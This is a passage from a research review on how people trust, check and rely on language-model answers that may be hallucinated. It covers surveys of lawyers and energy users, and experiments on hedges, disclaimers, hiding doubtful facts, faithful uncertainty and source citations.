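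The group with a significant loss is mixed too, because some people in it first learned of hallucinations from the survey's example. One wrote that every answer they had received from AI now made them feel insecure. Another had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and wondered whether to give it up. Ryser and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not count the people affected. These people can't account for the whole 31 percent, since 82 percent of participants already knew about hallucinations.

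Many of the reasons people gave concerned the stakes. One participant trusted ChatGPT "100%" when a mistake would not matter, but only 70 to 80% when the answer had to be correct. Another relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases but would never trust it on important, complex questions in unfamiliar fields.

Among participants, 38 percent said they always checked answers, 51 percent said they checked selectively and 11 percent said they never checked. One participant was more likely to check when an error would do more damage, when they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, and when the answer seemed illogical.

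The last of those conditions offers little protection against a plausible error. Most people would not find a heating value of 28.0 million Btu for coal coke odd, for example. Ryser and colleagues still recommend using intuition to spot hallucinations, especially when checking isn't feasible, although they warn that it can mislead. Participants could describe only the hallucinations they had noticed, which makes intuition look more effective than it is.

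All these figures are self-reports from a single point in time. Some participants contradicted themselves, writing both that they verified everything and that they accepted ChatGPT's summaries without question.

### What calibrated trust asks of a user

Trust means believing that a system's answers are correct, while reliance means acting on them. An engineer with a deadline may use a figure they doubt, and a lawyer may believe a citation but still look it up because judges have sanctioned lawyers who did not check.

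Ryser and colleagues use a 2004 model by Lee and See, in which trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trusting it more than that is overtrust, and trusting it less is undertrust. Calibrated trust has to vary with the kind of question, because accuracy does. GPT-5.4, for example, was much better at naming a power grid's connections when the question supplied them than when it had to recall them.

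By this standard, the participant who trusted ChatGPT less when the answer had to be correct was not necessarily calibrating that trust. ChatGPT does not become less accurate because an answer matters, although important questions may also be harder. Users should check answers more when the stakes are higher.

Suppose a user correctly believes that 75 percent of answers to a certain kind of question are right, and a reliable check takes 10 minutes. If acting on a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes, skipping the check wastes 0.25 × 20, or 5 minutes on average, so checking is not worthwhile. If acting on a wrong answer would waste 20 hours, skipping the check wastes 5 hours on average, so the user should check, even though their trust in the answer is the same in both cases.

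Few people could know that the figure is 75 percent, since they seldom learn whether the answers they did not check were right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates skepticism, verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Of the 18 studies it compares, nearly all measured reliance but only two examined skepticism. The paper also reports that direct, real-world studies of the chatbots organizations offer to customers or staff are still rare.

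### Experts and households with energy questions

Knowing a subject may not prevent overtrust, even though it should make errors easier to spot. Tsihrintzis, Sarmas and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Urban Domain*, studied how AI experts, energy experts and non-experts responded to ChatGPT on urban energy management. Their method, VIRTSI, treats trust, distrust and overtrust as separate states and tracks how each user moves between them. It also uses confusion matrices, tables that can show how often users accept wrong answers, a sign of overtrust, or reject right ones, a sign of distrust.

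The AI experts were skeptical because they knew the technology's limits, while the energy experts tended to overtrust ChatGPT. Non-experts were inconsistent. Tsihrintzis and colleagues think ChatGPT's confident answers probably influenced the energy experts. These experts may also have seen it answer familiar questions correctly and assumed it was equally good on others.

Understanding how models work may affect trust more than knowing the subject does. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) found that among 115 students in the UK, those who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less, while frequent users trusted it more. Lower trust is not always better calibrated, though, since a skeptical expert may reject correct answers.

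There is less evidence about households. QUBELL, a project of the UK's Energy Demand Research Centre, planned to survey how people use and trust language models for energy decisions. According to the centre's *Quantifying prevalence of use and biases in energy-related advice*, the team also planned to test at least three models on advice about cutting bills, choosing tariffs and shifting electricity use to other times. It planned to publish a paper and the survey data by mid-2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

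*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) describes what some people want from an AI agent that would represent them in energy decisions. One participant, who could not understand energy tariffs, would be "quite happy to let AI go ahead and find the best". But participants preferred, at first, an agent that gave advice and acted only with their permission. They also worried about agents from companies with an interest in the outcome, such as energy suppliers. Participants were discussing a future service, so their comments do not show how people would react to being put on the wrong tariff.

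Trust among the wider British public is fairly high. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63 and 70 percent of respondents trusted the models at least somewhat on each of several subjects, including legal matters and climate change. Regular users were more trusting, but their use may not be the reason. People who trust the models may use them more, and those who lost trust after an error may have stopped using them regularly.

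### Lawyers use AI more and worry more

Surveys of lawyers show that use of AI and concern about it are rising together. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026) covers 543 legal professionals in the UK, and its *2025–26 Australian Legal AI Survey Report* (2026) covers more than 1,000 in Australia. For law firm attorneys, Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) gives figures on use, and Law360's *The 2026 AI Survey* (2026) describes a change in attitudes among frequent users.

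| Group | Use | Trust or concern |
|---|---|---|
| UK legal professionals | 94% have adopted AI; 74% use it at least weekly | 83% worry about inaccurate output, up from 57% in early 2024 |
| Australian legal professionals | 69% use generative AI or plan to | 90% feel confident using AI; 39% name inaccurate output as their biggest concern |
| Law firm attorneys | 47% use AI three or more times a week, up from 27% in 2025 | Frequent users are becoming less positive and more neutral |

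The British survey counts every lawyer who has the concern, while the Australian one counts only those who rank it first, so British lawyers aren't necessarily twice as worried. A lawyer may also feel confident using AI without trusting its answers, because they know how to check them.

A British report from LexisNexis, which sells legal AI, emphasizes that 81 percent of lawyers feel more comfortable with tools grounded in legal sources. That comfort is a poor guide to accuracy, since Magesh and colleagues found that such tools, including one from LexisNexis, still hallucinated. The report also found, against the company's commercial interest, that using AI has done little to ease lawyers' concerns about its accuracy.

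Surveys of senior staff show similar results. Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Access at 83%, But Trust Issues Remain* (2026) reports on more than 200 leaders of law firms and in-house teams, about 54 percent of whom used AI tools often. The article concludes that trust and use reinforce each other. ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?* reports that only 37 percent of legal leaders trust generative AI for such decisions. In a survey reported by Legal Cheek (2026), 57 percent named accuracy and hallucinations as a concern, but 62 percent expected their team to use AI more over the next year. When asked what would raise their confidence, 41 percent chose mandatory human sign-off, and 15 percent said nothing would.

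Concern about errors has not stopped the profession as a whole from using AI. Individual lawyers may still have cut back after a bad experience, but these results can't show whether they did, because none compares lawyers who have encountered a false answer with lawyers who have not. The growing concern could come from personal experience, news about sanctions, or having more work that depends on AI.

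### What people do when they see errors

Experiments can show whether errors change behavior. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues had 577 American adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

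Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, so people did rely less on a tool that made more mistakes. But if they had expected the tool to succeed as often as it just had, each attempt would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Their bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own ability too.

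*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that as few as five confidently wrong predictions reduced users' trust over many later interactions. When a system was overconfident on only one type of question, users lost trust in it for that type, which is close to calibrated trust.

But people often don't find out that an answer was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters. In their first three experiments, 671 students answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about science, probability and logic. They then received advice on five of the questions, in most cases by discussing them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right for some students and always wrong for others.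 In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation. (The first experiment also included a model that was right half the time, as did the second.)

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
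|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers relied much less on a model that had misled them. When students did not learn the correct answers, the model's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it, and even the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. The rates are lower in the third experiment because the last question was one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, whereas in the first two it was one the student was unsure about.

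In the second experiment, too, lower trust did not come with less reliance. Students never learned the correct answers, but they rated the model that was always wrong as making more errors than the one that was always right (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). They still followed both equally often in the final conversation.

These results probably exaggerate how persuasive an ordinary chatbot is when it is wrong, because the researchers told the model to persuade and allowed it to make false claims. But feedback matters for specialist questions. A lawyer who looks up an invented case learns at once that it does not exist, whereas a household on an unsuitable tariff may never discover that the advice was bad.

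### Trust and checking over time

No published study seems to have tracked lawyers' or energy workers' use of language models before and after they met a false answer. The available studies that follow people over time mostly involve students and last from days to months.

For *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and again after a 10-day project. Average trust rose, though students gave incorrect code as one of the main reasons for trusting Copilot less. After the project, they stressed that a competent programmer has to check Copilot's work. Trust can therefore grow alongside a belief in checking, at least among programmers, who can run the code to see whether it works. About half of the students had never used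 Copilot, so trust may have risen partly because they learned what it could do.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people to 22 of 23, while participants became less confident that they could prove answers to harder problems correct. The samples were small and some people joined or left between surveys, so this is only weak evidence of what happens as AI use becomes routine.

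Many people say they check AI output for mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 and received 890 usable answers to an open question about checking. Three-quarters of those respondents wrote that they checked at least sometimes, but only 13 percent wrote that they always did. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the answers. About 11 percent checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, and Kelley and colleagues warn that this approach could miss less obvious errors.

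Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. The two findings are compatible because a person can check some answers and rely on others without checking.

How users check answers also matters. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), 46 percent of students' comments described a way of verifying answers. Of these, 70 percent mentioned other sources, such as lecture slides, and 30 percent mentioned going back to the same model, for instance to repeat the question or ask how confident it was. The second method, which Steven Schwartz used with *Varghese*, misses any error that the model repeats.

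## How the wording of an answer changes reliance on it

Many people check a chatbot's answer only when something about it looks wrong. A developer can influence whether they check by changing the wording, for instance by adding "I'm not sure, but" or removing a doubtful date. Such changes may help users rely less on wrong answers, but may instead make them rely less on correct ones. Users may also report more or less trust in the system without acting any differently.

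### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested whether readers can tell from a model's explanation how likely its answer is to be right. Across their two main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read a model's answers to 40 exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated the model's own confidence from its token probabilities, which participants did not see.

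The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers of ordinary explanations | Readers of matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' own confidence was a much better guide. Readers were also overconfident on the exam questions. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 10 percentage points for the model and 26 for readers. The choice of questions may have widened that gap, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini was right on 63 percent of the trivia questions in the experiment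 but 85 percent of the larger sample they came from.

In the second experiment, the models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more certain, and also when the explanation was longer. Long explanations did not help them spot errors. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and a statement of confidence. Length can therefore mislead a lawyer choosing between research tools, since Westlaw's answers were longer than those of Lexis+ AI and contained hallucinations more often.

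The last column of the table includes only ratings of explanations whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. Readers' judgment was better for these explanations, but Steyvers and colleagues chose the cutoffs for "low" and "high" confidence using the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, the figure for GPT-3.5 in that column was 0.65 instead of 0.69.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge when it was right but did not make their own answers more accurate, because most of them did not know enough to correct an answer they doubted. On the exam questions, participants also chose an answer, and 82 percent of the time it was the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. These figures imply that participants followed about 86 percent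 of the models' right answers and 78 percent of their wrong ones.

Asking a model to sound unsure can also change what it answers. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to explain briefly why it was unsure, it chose a wrong option.

### Hedges when users can check

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong, which they could check online. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

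| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Answered correctly | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges made participants less likely to agree with the AI and raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Neither kind significantly changed how trustworthy participants thought the system was, but first-person hedges made them less willing to use it.

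For the two groups that saw hedges, the figures show how often participants followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. They are calculated from the published accuracy rates.

| Hedge | AI answer | Followed without hedge | Followed with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Right | 92% | 89% |
| First-person | Wrong | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | Right | 95% | 83% |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 67% | 52% |

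Both kinds of hedge reduced reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones. This comparison was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall results.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web themselves for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. The chance to check may explain why hedges improved accuracy here but not in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Still, participants who saw no AI answers did best, because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

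Reliance also depends on the exact phrase used. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent with "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96 percent with "I am certain it's". Their trivia task did not use real model answers. Kim and colleagues' participants followed most of the hedged answers they saw, perhaps because those answers came with an explanation and links.

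Microsoft, where most of Kim's co-authors worked, includes first-person hedges as an example in its design guidance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with real users.

### A hedge on every answer

The results for first-person hedges can illustrate what might happen if a system hedged every answer. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. Suppose also that users follow right and wrong answers at the rates Kim and colleagues measured, and that users who reject a wrong answer end up with the right one.

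| | No hedges | Hedge on every answer | Hedge only on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, of 75 | 69 | 67 | 69 |
| Wrong answers followed, of 25 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Questions the user gets right | 80 | 80 | 82 |

Hedging every answer reduces the number that users follow from 83 to 79, but users still get 80 questions right because they avoid two wrong answers and reject two right ones. If the model were right 90 percent of the time, hedging every answer would lower users' accuracy from about 87 to 85 percent, because there would be more right answers to reject. Hedging every answer therefore becomes less useful as models improve. Kim and colleagues never hedged every answer, so real users might react differently.

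Even if the system hedged all 25 wrong answers and no others, the user's score would rise by only two questions, because people in the experiment followed almost half of the hedged wrong answers. Users might respond more strongly to hedges if they learned from experience that the system hedged only when it was likely to be wrong.

A general disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness as a hedge on every answer, because it does not single out the doubtful ones. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared a generic disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of language models, in a preregistered experiment with 500 people. The cards moderately lowered trust in the models for health information, by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards specific to health lowered it further. But they did not make people more confident in deciding when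 to rely on a model. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it does not show whether people became better at rejecting wrong answers.

### Hiding or blurring doubtful facts

A system can leave out a doubtful claim instead of marking it. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared five ways of presenting ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people to 148 IBM employees. In one of their examples, "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950", the part about Paris is doubtful. One version left the sentence unchanged, another highlighted the doubtful part, and a third highlighted the reliable part. The fourth replaced the doubtful part with "[..]", and the fifth made it vaguer, saying that he moved "to another country in the 1950s".

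Each participant read four biographies in one of the five versions. After each biography, they judged whether a statement about the person was correct, and they could open the person's Wikipedia page to check.

| Version | Judged the statement correctly | Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | Rated correctness of the biography (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 3.22 | 3.15 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 2.78 |
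| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 3.17 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 3.78 |

Removing the doubtful parts or making them vaguer raised trust compared with all three other versions. Both methods also led to significantly better judgments than highlighting the doubtful parts, but the improvement over the original text could be due to chance. Participants accepted fewer false statements with the vague version than with the highlighted one. The five versions did not differ significantly in how often participants rejected true statements.

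The higher trust was largely deserved, because the edited biographies were more accurate. On average, 43 percent of the facts in the originals were false. Human annotators had labelled every fact and the researchers checked the vague versions by hand, whereas a real system would have to rely on an imperfect detector.

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of the false facts and wrongly flags 20 percent of the true ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80. The average biography had about 34 facts, 19 true and 15 false. Removing everything the detector flagged would leave about 15 true facts and 3 false ones. The biography would be much more accurate, but about one in six of its remaining facts would still be false, with nothing to mark them. Readers might trust those facts more than before because the obvious errors had gone.

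Do and Geyer warn that their results do not apply to flawed systems or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. Readers can see from the "[..]" that something is missing, but they can mistake a vague phrase for the model's original answer. An engineer who needs a heating value to one decimal place would notice a vague figure, but a client reading a contract summary might not notice a vague clause.

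Showing doubt can change trust, although highlighting did not do so here. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) tested six ways of showing how factual each part of an answer was, and all six raised trust above the baseline. People who had first thought the answer inaccurate came to trust the model more, while those who had thought it accurate came to trust it less. Each participant saw a set of designs, which may have made the benefits of the scores more obvious than they would have been to people who saw only one.

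### Matching each hedge to the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", meaning that a model should hedge an answer only when it is uncertain about it. A model counts as uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting answer when asked again. For example, it should express doubt if it gives three different heating values for coal coke in ten attempts, but state the value plainly if it gives the same one every time.

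Faithfulness differs from calibration. A model that attaches "I'm 60 percent sure" to every answer can be perfectly calibrated, but it is not faithful if its answers to some questions never vary while its answers to others change with each attempt. A model that firmly states the same wrong heating value every time is faithful on that question, but it is badly calibrated if it does this often.

The aim of faithful hedging is to keep useful answers that a stricter system would withhold. If a well-calibrated model has 60 percent confidence in each of 100 answers, abstaining avoids about 40 errors but also loses about 60 correct answers. Faithful hedging gives the user all 100, each with a warning.

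Yona and colleagues think it is feasible for a model to match its wording to its own confidence, because this doesn't require it to determine whether an answer is true. A developer can estimate the model's confidence by sampling several answers to the same question. They cite early progress with prompts and further training, and evidence that reasoning models express their confidence better. Current models are still far from doing this reliably and usually sound sure even when their answers conflict.

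Training a model to hedge faithfully is difficult because the right wording depends on what the model has learned so far. An example that trains a model to express doubt about a fact becomes misleading once the model has learned that fact. The model might also learn a superficial pattern, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. Faithful hedging is possible in principle, but nobody has yet built a model that does so reliably.

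Even a perfectly faithful model would state some falsehoods with confidence. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only more knowledge will remove them. They include errors that a model repeats every time it is asked, as it might with a legal rule that many documents stated before a court overturned it.

Vague questions cause a similar difficulty. If a model always interprets "this chief" as Geronimo, its answers will agree with each other, so there is no sign of doubt to prompt a hedge. Yona and colleagues want models to distinguish between sources of doubt, so that a user sees "It depends on what you meant by X" in one case and "I do not recall X" in another, but that would help only if the model detected the ambiguity.

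Steyvers and colleagues ran the closest test of the proposal so far, matching the wording of answers to a model's confidence. Readers became better at judging which answers were right, but they could benefit from this only if they had another source of information. Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random, so their experiment shows that people respond to hedges but does not test hedges that match the model's confidence.

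### Whether users would heed frequent hedges

Users may stop noticing frequent hedges, or grow tired of them. The experiments were too short to show whether this happens. Kim and colleagues' participants typically finished in about 20 minutes, though one already found the system "very non-committal" and hard to trust. Everyday use offers little evidence either, because current models seldom hedge unprompted.

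Yona and colleagues reply that a model can attach doubt to a single date or line of code instead of the whole answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested visual markers of this kind. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on uncertain words.

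Shading individual words to show uncertainty increased agreement with the AI, the opposite of the intended effect. Participants who saw the shading agreed 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for those shown no uncertainty information. Scores for each reasoning step did not change agreement, but participants who saw them checked less, clicking a link on 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent and searching the web on 25 percent instead of 34 percent. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or general trust in the system.

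These results weaken the case for small, local warnings but don't refute it. The shading came from the probability of each word, which can be low simply because the model could have phrased the same fact differently. Faithful uncertainty depends instead on whether the meaning of the answer would change. The step scores may also have made people feel that they had already examined the answer, as checking a source would.

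### When professionals want a source

Professionals may prefer a source to an expression of uncertainty, because a lawyer needs something to cite in court and an engineer needs a table that supports a figure. Yona and colleagues reply that a system still needs to recognize its own uncertainty to decide when to search and how much weight to give a document that contradicts what it learned in training. Such a system could search when it is uncertain, before the user sees any answer.

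Sources can mislead professionals too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone and then after seeing a RAG system's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the system's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

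The physicians' reliance depended strongly on whether they thought at least one source supported the system's answer:

| Situation | Saw support | Saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept their own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Physicians were more willing to accept the system's answers, both correct and wrong, when a source seemed to support the system. The second row is based on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the cases with apparent support may have been more confusing in other ways.

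Whether the sources appeared to support an answer was still a useful signal of its accuracy. On the questions that three physicians rated, the system was right 93 percent of the time when most of them thought the sources supported its answer, and 66 percent of the time otherwise. That implies an AUROC of about 0.70, at the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues give for models' own confidence signals. Reading the sources was therefore not a near-perfect way for these physicians to spot errors.

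*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which citations raised trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Legal research tools pose the same risk. No published experiment seems to have tested hedged answers on lawyers or energy engineers. The physicians saw no hedges either, so it is unknown whether a hedge beside a citation would make a professional read the source more critically.
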